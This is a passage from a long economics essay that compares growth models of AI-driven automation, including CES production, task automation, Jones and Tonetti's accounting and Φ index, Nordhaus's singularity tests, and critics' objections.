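A quantity that grows like this reaches infinity at a finite date if the exponent is above one, which happens exactly when mn is above one. Depreciation does not prevent this, because it removes only a fixed proportion of k, while the term in aⁿ grows faster than k.

Trammell and Korinek reach the same condition more quickly by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. This assumption is a good guide to the threshold, but it fails near the singularity because output grows faster than people can build capital from it.

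An explosion in this sense need not be fast. With the values of one half above, η = 1 and no depreciation, the equations have a solution in which output grows at the rate 7/(T − t), where T is the date of the singularity. If growth is 3.5 per cent today, T is 200 years away. For several decades, growth would stay within the range of an ordinary country doing well. It would reach 7 per cent after 100 years, 14 per cent after 150 and 28 per cent after 175.

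The example is also generous about research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors of how the returns to research effort compare with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The ratio is about one third for the economy as a whole. Call it r. If η is 1 and machines do the same share x of the tasks in goods and in research, the gain is r·x/(1−x), so growth explodes only if

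$$x > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

With r at one third, machines have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who account for the average ability of researchers falling as their numbers grow, later estimated r at about three fifths, which gives a threshold of five eighths. The halves in the example correspond to r = 2, at which a third of the tasks would be enough.

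World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a much lower threshold of 13 per cent of tasks, and finds that automating 8 per cent would double long-run growth. In the simple formula, r would have to be nearly 7 for a threshold that low. Trammell and Korinek get an r of about 5 for semiconductors, if that industry has borrowed nothing from research elsewhere. Below the threshold, long-run growth comes from population growth, multiplied by 1/(1 − gain). This multiplier rises from 5 to 10 as the gain rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which is why the doubling point lies close to the threshold. According to the column, the 13 per cent figure depends on Zeira's Cobb-Douglas assumption.

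### The same economy with σ slightly below one

Cobb-Douglas is the CES case in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, equals one. The singularity with half the tasks automated occurs in that case, but not if σ is even slightly lower. Aghion and colleagues themselves note that with σ below one, growth rates do not explode unless machines can do every task.

The outcome is different if only σ changes, in both goods and research, and the example's other parameters stay the same, including η = 1. Machines do half of the tasks forever, and there is one unit of workers and one of researchers. Capital still accumulates, but with a given stock of ideas it can now raise output only up to a ceiling, which the CES formula puts at 2^(1/(1−σ)). Research has the same ceiling. As research approaches it, the flow of new ideas depends only on √A, so the stock of ideas grows in proportion to the square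 of time. Ideas grow at about 2 per cent a year a century into that phase, and at about 1 per cent a century later. Output no longer heads towards infinity, and growth slowly fades unless the number of researchers rises.

The table below shows how soon the ceiling matters. The first four columns give output from different amounts of capital with the stock of ideas held fixed, and the last gives the amount of capital at which the gain falls below one. When σ is not one, the formula for the gain uses capital's current share of costs in place of α and b, and that share shrinks as capital becomes abundant. In the example, the gain starts at 2 and reaches one when capital's share has fallen from a half to a third.

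| σ | Output, 10 units of capital | 1,000 units | 1 million units | Ceiling | Capital at which the gain falls below one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 63 | 2,000 | none | never |
| 0.99 | 6.3 | 60 | 1,572 | about 10³⁰ | about 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 46 | 585 | about 1 million | about 524,000 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 33 | 177 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 | 2 |

For values of σ near one, the gap from Cobb-Douglas is roughly

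$$\ln Y_{CD} - \ln Y_{CES} \approx \frac{1-\sigma}{8\sigma}\left(\ln\frac{K}{L}\right)^2$$

This is the second-order term that Baqaee and Farhi added to Hulten's theorem, applied in a new setting. The gap depends on the square of a logarithm, so it widens very slowly when 1 − σ is small. With σ at 0.99 and a thousand times as much capital, output is only 6 per cent lower than in the Cobb-Douglas economy.

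In the economy that is 200 years from its singularity, capital takes about 64 years to grow tenfold. By then, an economy with σ = 0.9 would produce 7 per cent less than a Cobb-Douglas economy with the same ideas and capital. That gap amounts to about a tenth of a per cent a year, too little to detect in the growth statistics. The fall in capital's share of income, from 50 to 44 per cent, would be easier to detect. At σ = 0.99, the share would still be above 49 per cent, so that change would be hard to detect too.

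The objection is decisive at σ = 0.5, where the loop loses its force once capital has doubled. At σ = 0.99 the objection is still true but has no practical importance, because the loop loses its force only when capital per worker has grown by a factor of 10²⁹. No economy will ever reach that level, and something other than σ would have stopped the growth long before. Jones and Tonetti put σ well below one and find that growth accelerates very slowly.

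The objection also assumes that machines never take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and Halperin, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

### Growth from capital alone when σ is above one

When σ is above one, saving alone can keep the economy growing without a loop through research, as in the earlier example with σ = 2. The growth rate approaches sB − d, where B is the output that one unit of capital produces when capital is so abundant that workers hardly matter. According to Trammell and Korinek, leaving depreciation aside, long-run growth is the lower of sB and the growth rate of labour's productivity when σ is below one, and the higher of the two when σ is above one. Moving σ from below one to above one therefore speeds up growth whenever sB is the larger of the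 two.

If machines also improve, so that B rises every year, the result is a Type I explosion. People may keep working throughout, though for a shrinking share of total income.

William Nordhaus explored this route in a 2021 paper on whether an economic singularity was approaching. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, his typical simulation has a constant workforce, capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, and an elasticity of 1.25 between labour and information capital. Growth accelerates in this simulation even though the pace of innovation is constant.

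The acceleration is slow because the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1.25, which is not far above one. In a CES function, multiplying effective capital per worker by x multiplies the ratio of capital's share to labour's share by x^((σ−1)/σ). With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker has to grow about a thousandfold to raise capital's share from one third to two thirds. Improvements of 10 per cent a year would take 72 years to achieve this on their own, though capital accumulation would shorten that time. With σ at 2, a sixteenfold increase would be enough.

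Nordhaus also considered substitution by consumers. The price of computing falls quickly, and if people readily replace other goods with things that computers produce, a growing share of the economy's capital goes into computing. Total consumption eventually grows as fast as consumption of computer-made goods. If the two kinds of goods are instead gross complements, people consume ever more computing but spend an ever smaller share of their income on it. Trammell and Korinek don't count even the case of easy substitution as an explosion, because growth rises to a higher rate and stays there.

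This version lacks an explanation of why σ would rise above one, which Nordhaus simply assumes. Trammell and Korinek say that most evidence puts the elasticity between capital and labour below one today. Aghion and colleagues expect the same in research on theoretical grounds, because if capital and researchers were gross substitutes, ordinary capital accumulation would already lead to infinite incomes in finite time, even without AI.

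### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Because growth with σ above one leaves traces, Nordhaus could look for them. He proposed six signs:

- capital and labour are gross substitutes;
- productivity growth is rising;
- capital's share of income is rising;
- the ratio of capital to output is rising, perhaps at an increasing rate;
- information technology makes up a growing part of the capital stock;
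- more productivity growth is escaping the official accounts.

The results were mostly negative. *Failed Singularity Model* reports that the best estimates for four of the six tests had the opposite sign from what the theory predicts. For instance, productivity growth was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, summarises its conclusion as no singularity before 2100. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek wrote that extending the tests to that year had not changed the conclusions.

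Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is a running update on twelve indicators for the United States. On July 1, 2026, it reported no decisive evidence of a transformation. The Lab rated two indicators as strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. It rated four as mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation. The other six were neutral, including the growth of output, TFP and labour productivity, which an explosion would eventually have to raise.

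The two strong ratings are weaker than they sound. The Lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019 and compares recent values with the trend's level in 2010. An indicator that has risen steadily for decades can therefore count as strong evidence even if its trend has not changed, and the Lab describes both of these indicators as continuing an old upward trend. Trammell and Korinek consider the rise in the capital share modest and easy to explain by other forces.

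The Lab dropped three of the original tests. It found σ too hard to measure promptly and consistently, and it had no regular source of data on productivity left out of the accounts. The more serious problem was with the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus expected to rise. If growth comes from better machines, the ratio eventually falls because each unit of capital produces more.

Negative results from tests like these are only weak evidence against a singularity that starts in research, because growth would change so abruptly that the economic data might show hardly any sign of it beforehand.

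### Robots that are too expensive to use

σ may not need to rise at all. Suppose engineers already know how to build a robot that can do any job, but each one costs far more than the worker it would replace. Nobody builds any, so people and machines look like complements in the data. Then the price falls or wages rise, and firms start building the robots. Trammell and Korinek review several models of this kind, in which machines could do every task but people still do many of them.

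In one of these models, capital serves either as equipment, which helps workers, or as robots, which replace them. Equipment has a Cobb-Douglas exponent α, and one unit of capital turned into robots does the work of θ people, so a robot equal to one person costs 1/θ. Firms start to build robots when

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With α at one third, robots become worth building when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. A million-dollar robot would be worth building in an economy with more than 500,000 dollars of capital per worker. Ordinary growth raises capital per worker every year, so the economy eventually reaches this threshold even if robots never improve. From then on, an extra machine can always replace an extra worker, output is proportional to a weighted sum of capital and labour, and the economy behaves more and more like the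 AK model.

Robin Hanson worked out a version with land in 2001. Output is Cobb-Douglas in equipment, labour and land, with exponents a, b and 1 − a − b, and the productivity of capital grows at a rate g. Before robots are worth using, output grows at ag/(1−a). Afterwards capital can do the work of labour too, and growth jumps to

$$g_Y = \frac{a+b}{1-a-b}\,g$$

If equipment has an exponent of 0.35, labour 0.60 and land 0.05, growth rises from 0.54g to 19g. If only equipment improves while robots stay as they are, it rises to 7g. In Hanson's own calculation, which has more realistic details and capital whose productivity doubles every two years, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. Land keeps these rates from accelerating. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and their share isn't noticeably rising, so land slows growth only mildly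 for now. It would slow growth much more if σ between land and everything else were below one, because land would then eventually limit output however many robots there were.

These models assume that people can turn output directly into robots. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray asked what happens if making robots takes labour as well as capital. In their model, a robot can be worse at building robots than at other work, so in a robot factory it replaces only a fraction D of a person. If D is ½, growth takes off only if, with enough equipment, an extra person in the factory adds more than two robots to its output. One robot, doing half a person's work, then produces more than one new robot, so robots can multiply without human help. If the condition fails, people remain the scarce input in robot-making, and robots increase the maximum level of output but leave it finite. If it holds, the economy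 grows without limit even though σ between capital and labour is below one both in the robot factories and in the rest of the economy.

Growth therefore depends much more on whether machines can build more machines than on whether they can do every task. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, machines build all new machines, while consumer goods still need workers in a Cobb-Douglas combination. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If capital grows by 20 per cent a year and α is one third, consumption grows by 6.7 per cent a year, even if no further tasks in the consumer sector are automated. This result again requires σ to equal one. With σ below one in the consumer sector, consumption growth is limited by how fast workers become more productive.

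The Stanford tracker checks for such a loop directly by measuring, for each industry, the share of spending on its product that goes to capital across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines make the product entirely by themselves. The share for electronics has been flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier in the century.

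Better robots can even shrink an economy. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff described an economy where young people work and save, and old people live off their savings. A more productive robot lowers wages, so the young save less, the next generation has less capital, and output ends up lower than before. This result depends on saving coming out of wages. Andrew Berg and coauthors point out that in reality people who live mainly on capital income save more than wage earners do, so robots would speed up growth.

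### Labour as an input that can be accumulated

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI could make growth explosive by turning labour back into an input that people can accumulate, as it was for most of history. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this loop to explain why growth in world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for about 150 years.

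An AI system that can do a person's work would restore the feedback loop, since people can use output to build more such systems. If capital and workers both double, output doubles, even with no new ideas. If some of the additional workers do research, ideas increase too, and output more than doubles. In the formula for the gain, α approaches one, so the first factor, η/(1−α), grows without limit. The gain is then above one for any positive b, however hard ideas have become to find. If land accounts for 5 per cent of costs, α stops at 0.95 and the first factor at 20 when η is 1. With r at one third, the economy-wide estimate, growth would still explode if machines did more than 15 per cent of research.

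Erdil and Besiroglu add that an AI workforce could expand quickly. A human population takes decades to double, but according to figures that Trammell and Korinek cite, the computing power of the world's Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years.

In its strongest form, the argument assumes AI that can replace people almost everywhere. If AI does only some of the tasks, the Cobb-Douglas threshold applies again when σ is one, and the ceiling applies when σ is below one. The third argument still holds when σ is below one, because even a one-off gain can mean very fast growth if it happens quickly. In the earlier example with σ = ½ and 100 units of capital per worker, raising the automated share from a half to nine tenths increased output from 4 to 55. An economy that made this change over a century would grow by 2.7 per cent a year. If the change took twenty years, growth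 would be 14 per cent a year, even though σ is well below one and the model has no singularity.

According to Trammell and Korinek, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds that growth would become at least ten times faster if AI matched people at all cognitive tasks this century.

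## The view that unautomated tasks hold growth back

When σ is below one, the tasks that people still do limit growth from automation. William Baumol described a version of this problem, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. He observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly expand. Aghion and colleagues conclude from this that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

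Suppose people want exactly one haircut for every shirt they buy, and each initially takes an hour of work. Shirt-making becomes 4 per cent more productive every year, and haircutting never improves. Output grows by 2 per cent a year at first, because shirts account for half of all costs. After 50 years, a shirt takes eight minutes to make, shirts account for only 12 per cent of costs, and growth has fallen below half a per cent a year, even though shirt-making is still improving at 4 per cent. If people would give up haircuts for enough extra shirts, so that σ was above one, spending would shift towards shirts and growth would rise towards 4 per cent.

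The term "weak links" is associated with Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to damage only one link to do great harm.

Supporters of this view often cite the history of American growth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's argument, US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and computers. None of these inventions changed the long-run rate. In slides from May 2026, Jones suggests that they may have kept growth from slowing down. This pattern is consistent with weak links, but we would also see it if ideas had become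 harder to find.

### Why automation dilutes capital

In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share is

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}$$

where β is the automated share. With σ below one, automation raises the ratio and capital accumulation lowers it. The second effect is Baumol's, with machine-made goods in the place of shirts. With σ = ½, doubling capital per worker halves the ratio. If machines did half of the tasks to begin with, they would have to take over another 9 per cent of all tasks to bring the ratio back.

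Automation also changes how productive capital and labour appear to be. The same model can be written as Y = A·F(BK, CL), where F is a CES function with fixed weights and

$$B = \beta^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}, \qquad C = (1-\beta)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

As β rises, C rises and B falls. If σ is ½ and machines go from doing half of the tasks to three quarters, C rises from 4 to 16 and B falls from 4 to about 1.8. Output changes exactly as if every worker had become four times as productive and every machine less than half as productive.

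The fourfold gain for labour has two parts. The same workers now cover half as many tasks, so each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and half as many labour tasks could hold output back. Both effects are reversed for capital, since each automated task gets a third less capital and output now requires capital in one and a half times as many tasks.

With σ = 2 the formulas become B = β and C = 1 − β, so the same automation raises B by half and cuts C in half. Machines are still spread more thinly, but when tasks can replace one another, automating another task gives machines an extra use without adding a requirement they have to meet, and this gain outweighs the thinner spreading. Output rises in both cases, provided there is more capital on each automated task than labour on each remaining one. At σ = 1 neither formula applies, and automation changes the exponents instead.

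This result explains how growth could have stayed steady through centuries of automation. When σ is below one, automation acts like technology that makes workers more effective, which is the usual source of steady growth, even though all the technical progress consists of using machines.

### Steady, accelerating and fading growth from the same function

Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction x (the automation rate) of the remaining labour tasks each year. The workforce and A are constant, so automation is the only source of growth. C grows at the rate x/(1 − σ), and in the long run output does too.

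Growth in the simulation is steady. Capital's share of income starts at zero, because machines do none of the tasks at first, and rises towards about one third. Machines eventually do almost every task, but workers still receive about two thirds of income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

This can happen, for example, when σ is ½, x is 1 per cent a year, people save 20 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Long-run growth is then 2 per cent a year. With these values, capital's long-run share is the sum of the growth and depreciation rates divided by the saving rate, 0.07/0.20, or 35 per cent. If machines do no tasks at first, they do 63 per cent after a century and 95 per cent after three centuries.

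The steady growth comes from holding x constant. Suppose instead that machines take over one per cent of *all* tasks each year, starting when half are already automated. The same number of tasks is automated every year, but that number is a growing fraction of the tasks that remain.

| Tasks that machines do | Automation rate x | Growth of C, σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% |
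| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 98% | 50% | 100% |

After 50 years no labour tasks are left and the economy becomes an AK economy. If automation stops at 95 per cent, C never exceeds 400. Output then approaches a ceiling and growth fades, unless workers get better at the last 5 per cent of tasks or A rises. Growth also fades if automation never stops but x shrinks towards zero, as it would if each task were harder to automate than the one before.

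These outcomes all come from the same production function with the same σ. Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists could not choose between such paths because they did not know enough about how automation happens.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure the automation rate and use it to explain past growth. They warn that the numbers below, from their March 2026 draft, may change.

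In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. They keep the list of tasks fixed because, when σ is below one, adding another essential task could easily reduce output. Inventions are new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS.

At first their model seems to imply that automation contributes nothing to growth. A firm replaces a worker with a machine at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves no money. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker mostly does not. If p_K and p_L are the rates at which machines and workers improve at the tasks they do, z is growth from other sources, and κ is capital's share of income, then

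$$\text{TFP growth} = z + p_L + \kappa\,(p_K - p_L)$$

Whether the last term counts as automation depends partly on how automation is defined. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms, where the answer depends on how long a firm like Google counts as new.

TFP in the US private business sector grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti use output and income shares to calculate that C (which they call A) grew by 2.3 per cent a year over this period, while B fell by 1.0 per cent a year. Capital dilution, in which firms spread their machines over more and more tasks, is a more plausible explanation for the fall than machines getting steadily worse. Alwyn Young had earlier found the same fall in different US data.

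C grows because of better workers, other progress and automation. If workers are equally productive at every task, its growth rate is z + p_L + x/(1 − σ), so anyone who knows x can separate automation's contribution from the rest.

No statistical agency measures x, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list tasks that had been essential to a sector since 1950 and that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. They then averaged the estimates. For private business, the automated share was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining labour tasks each year. The rate was 1.6 per cent in retail and 4.2 per cent in computers and electronics.

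The method is rough. The printed ChatGPT instructions for the motor vehicle industry refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to get standard errors.

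Jones and Tonetti read the evidence on substitution as putting σ at 0.3. At that value, automation accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, of C's growth, slightly more than the total. Better workers and other progress together contributed at most −0.1 per cent a year. Dividing the rest of TFP growth by capital's share of 35 per cent, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers. In the five industries they study, the gap is at least 3.2 points in agriculture and as much as 9.5 points in computers.

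The words "at least" depend on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks that use more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, like inverting matrices, are often easy for machines. The assumption is plausible for arithmetic but less obviously so for cleaning or caring for patients, which use a lot of labour and are hard to automate.

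They then ask how much growth the economy would have lost if firms had been unable to automate any more tasks after 1950. In this scenario, machines still improve at their historical rate, but firms can use them only for the third of tasks that machines already did. As those tasks become cheap, capital's share of income falls from about a third to almost zero, whereas it actually rose to 42 per cent. Each improvement in machines therefore adds less to output than the last, and at least 87 per cent of TFP growth disappears.

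The loss is smaller in individual industries. It is at least 57 per cent in motor vehicles, 50 per cent in retail and software, and 20 per cent in computers, but automation in these industries stops only in 1987, so the loss has less time to build up. In agriculture, where automation stops in 1950, the loss is 28 per cent, partly because capital already had a much larger share of farm income.

### How far the accounting depends on ChatGPT

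Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation for other values of σ and for an automation rate half as high. These are the results for private business.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from workers and other sources, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over workers, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
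| TFP growth lost without automation after 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

A loss of 134 per cent means productivity would have fallen. The conclusion that automation caused most growth holds at all three values of σ, including 0.1.

But the conclusion no longer holds if the automation rate is halved. Machines' guaranteed lead over workers falls to 0.1 points, and in software it becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss from freezing automation in this case, but it can't exceed machines' lead multiplied by capital's share, so the guaranteed loss is at most about 3 per cent of TFP growth, down from 87 per cent.

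A moderate error in the rate would be enough for this to happen. If machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, halving the rate means that they do about 64 per cent today instead of 81 per cent. I can't think of an easy way to decide between those figures, because it is unclear what counts as one task and when a task is fully automated. The result is therefore much less certain than "at least 87 per cent" suggests.

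The answer has also changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated machines' lead at 5 points or more and the loss at essentially all TFP growth. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

### Two simulations of the future

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Firms and governments spend a fixed fraction of output on research. New ideas improve both machines and workers, but machines much more. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Because research uses the same goods as everything else, automating production automates research too.

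They calibrate this model in two ways. The first assumes that AI continues the historical pattern, with machines gaining on workers by 3.6 points a year, as in private business. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, gaining 9.5 points a year. Both calibrations set σ to 0.3 and assume that workers become 0.5 per cent better at their tasks each year, a number Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

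Three long-run cases differ in what happens to the last few tasks:

- If people must always do some tasks, capital's share falls to zero and growth eventually slows to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which workers improve.
- If machines can do every task by some finite date, capital's share rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes.
- If the labour tasks shrink towards zero but never quite run out, capital's share settles at about 36 per cent. Growth may then approach a constant rate or explode, depending on the other parameters.

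In the first calibration, growth rises from 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. The three long-run cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so the forecast for this century would be almost the same even if it were certain that machines would one day do everything.

In the second calibration, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth at about twice its long-run trend of 2 per cent, so 2060 means forty years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

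Jones's May slides show somewhat faster growth in both and label the second "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blog Bayesian Investor reports that growth in the second reaches 13 per cent by 2040, and gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ alone would slow growth, because the weak links hold output back more, so other changes to the calibration must have more than offset this.

### The index of increasing returns

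The two calibrations differ in how strongly the loop from ideas to output and back to ideas reinforces itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with an index, Φ, for the case in which the labour tasks shrink towards zero:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}\left(\theta_L + \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,\theta_K\right)$$

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which workers and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, κ is now capital's long-run share, λ is the exponent on research spending, and φ is the exponent on existing ideas.

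Growth explodes when the index Φ is above one. Φ has the same role as the gain in the Cobb-Douglas economy that reached a singularity with half of its tasks automated. In the first calibration, θ_L is 0.5 and θ_K is 4.13. With κ at 36 per cent, 1 per cent more ideas eventually raises output per person by about 2.9 per cent, once firms have built more capital and automated more tasks. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, 1 per cent more research spending eventually supports a third of a per cent more ideas. Φ is the product of these two effects, 0.95. In the second calibration, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

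When Φ is below one, growth approaches Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 per cent a year, that limit is 19 per cent a year. So even the "business as usual" calibration eventually leads to growth that no economy has ever sustained, though only after a very long time. The limit is also highly sensitive to Φ, falling to 9 per cent a year if Φ is 0.90.

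There is a discrepancy in the March draft here. Capital's long-run share is supposed to be

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\mu(1-\sigma)}$$

where μ describes how quickly machines' advantage falls off towards the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti give μ as 3.46 and σ as 0.3 and report a share of 0.36. The formula actually gives 0.41. With that share the two values of Φ would be 1.13 and 2.50, and growth would explode in both calibrations.

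The labels for μ and μ₀ were most likely mixed up. μ₀ is listed as 3.93, and if that is the value of μ, the formula gives a share of 0.36 and values of 0.95 and 2.06, exactly as printed. The simulated share also settles at about 36 per cent, so the printed results are probably right.

Even so, the first calibration's Φ of 0.95 is very close to the boundary. Φ reaches one when capital's long-run share is 37.7 per cent, and the actual share in 2023 was 42 per cent. The calibration therefore doesn't rule out an explosion if the historical pattern continues.

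Whether Φ is above or below one hardly matters for this century. In the January draft the baseline Φ was above one, and income in 2060 was 19 per cent higher than with constant growth. In the March draft it was below one, and the gain was 13 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the time until an explosion is 1/((Φ − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. With Φ at 1.13 and growth at 2 per cent, that is nearly 400 years. With Φ at 2.06 and growth at 4.2 per cent, it is 23 years, though the full simulation takes about 40 because of the weak links.

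Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses quantities closer to the data:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{p_L + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

where g_Y is initial output growth, which they set at 3 per cent. The elasticity and the automation rate enter only through x/(1 − σ), the same expression that determined growth in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. With σ at 0.3, raising x from 1.7 to 4 per cent increases Φ from about 1 to about 2. To get the same increase with x at 1.7 per cent, σ would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. That would be a very large revision to the production function, and yet a faster pace of automation has the same effect while leaving the function alone.

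### Critics who expect faster automation

The critics mostly accept that essential tasks can hold growth back, but doubt that the past seventy years are a good guide to how quickly machines will take over those tasks. Responding to the January draft, Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

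In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. Coey objects that companies have a strong reason to aim their research at bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. I find this the most persuasive of Coey's points, because the weak-link argument itself implies that the reward for removing a weak link keeps growing. That doesn't mean the research will succeed. Jones's slides give the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 DARPA competition, despite the obvious reward.

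Coey also doubts that λ and φ will stay the same. φ should rise if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, and λ should rise if it helps them choose better experiments. Raising φ from −2 to −1 in the first calibration, with everything else unchanged, increases Φ from 0.95 to 1.43. Ideas would still get harder to find, but more slowly. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI in particular.

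Another suggestion is to add a third input, digital workers, which companies could accumulate much faster than people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, software that does a task by itself already counts as capital and is a perfect substitute for a worker at that task. Digital workers would speed up growth if they were good at the tasks that machines now do badly, but a model without a third input can include the same assumption about machine productivity.

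Coey also argues that people often use AI as a tool instead of handing the whole task over to it. In that case, better machines would also make workers better at the bottleneck tasks, and p_L could be well above 0.5 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's accounting suggests that this did not happen much in the past, although that finding depends on the ChatGPT estimates. Coey offers no growth forecast and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

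Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because the blogger expects robots to be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people might still do for several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a patient with dementia who is confused at night. The blogger expects machines to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

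The evidence for this is mainly that the evaluation organisation METR has found a rapid increase in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and that other benchmarks show similar trends. These results show fast progress on cognitive work, but extending them to physical work is a much bigger step. The blogger supports that step with robotics research on dexterity and an argument that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. However, Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they could hardly show a recent change of pace.

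Complementary tasks don't rule out very fast growth. GATE, a 2025 model by the research group Epoch AI, also has them, and Jones and Tonetti list it among the works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth. What σ does is determine how fast automation has to be. If capital's share is steady and automation is the only source of growth, growth of 30 per cent a year requires an automation rate of 0.3 × (1 − σ):

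| | Automation rate | Time for the remaining labour tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US private business, 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Needed for 30% growth, σ = 0.5 | 15% | 4.6 years |
| Needed for 30% growth, σ = 0.3 | 21% | 3.3 years |
| Needed for 30% growth, σ = 0.2 | 24% | 2.9 years |

Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the required rate by about 60 per cent, but at any of these values the required rate is more than eight times the historical rate for private business. Within this range of σ, the disagreement about growth is mostly about x. That would not be true if σ were close to one, because a small automation rate would then be enough for rapid growth.

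The critics' case is strongest if automation jumps suddenly instead of rising gradually. Specialised machines remove one weak link at a time because each task needs its own invention. A robot that can learn any job removes many at once, including those that a century of specialised machines didn't automate. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects the remaining limits to be things like energy. On this view, full automation would begin to matter within a decade, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration it makes no visible difference for 75 years.

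## The view that the form stops mattering once machines can do all essential work

Critics of slow-growth forecasts expect machines to take over the weak links eventually. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where this has happened and finds that the form of the production function hardly matters. Output ends up proportional to the sum of machines and workers, with each worker counted as the machine time he or she saves, whether tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, a CES function or some less familiar form.

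### Premises and definitions

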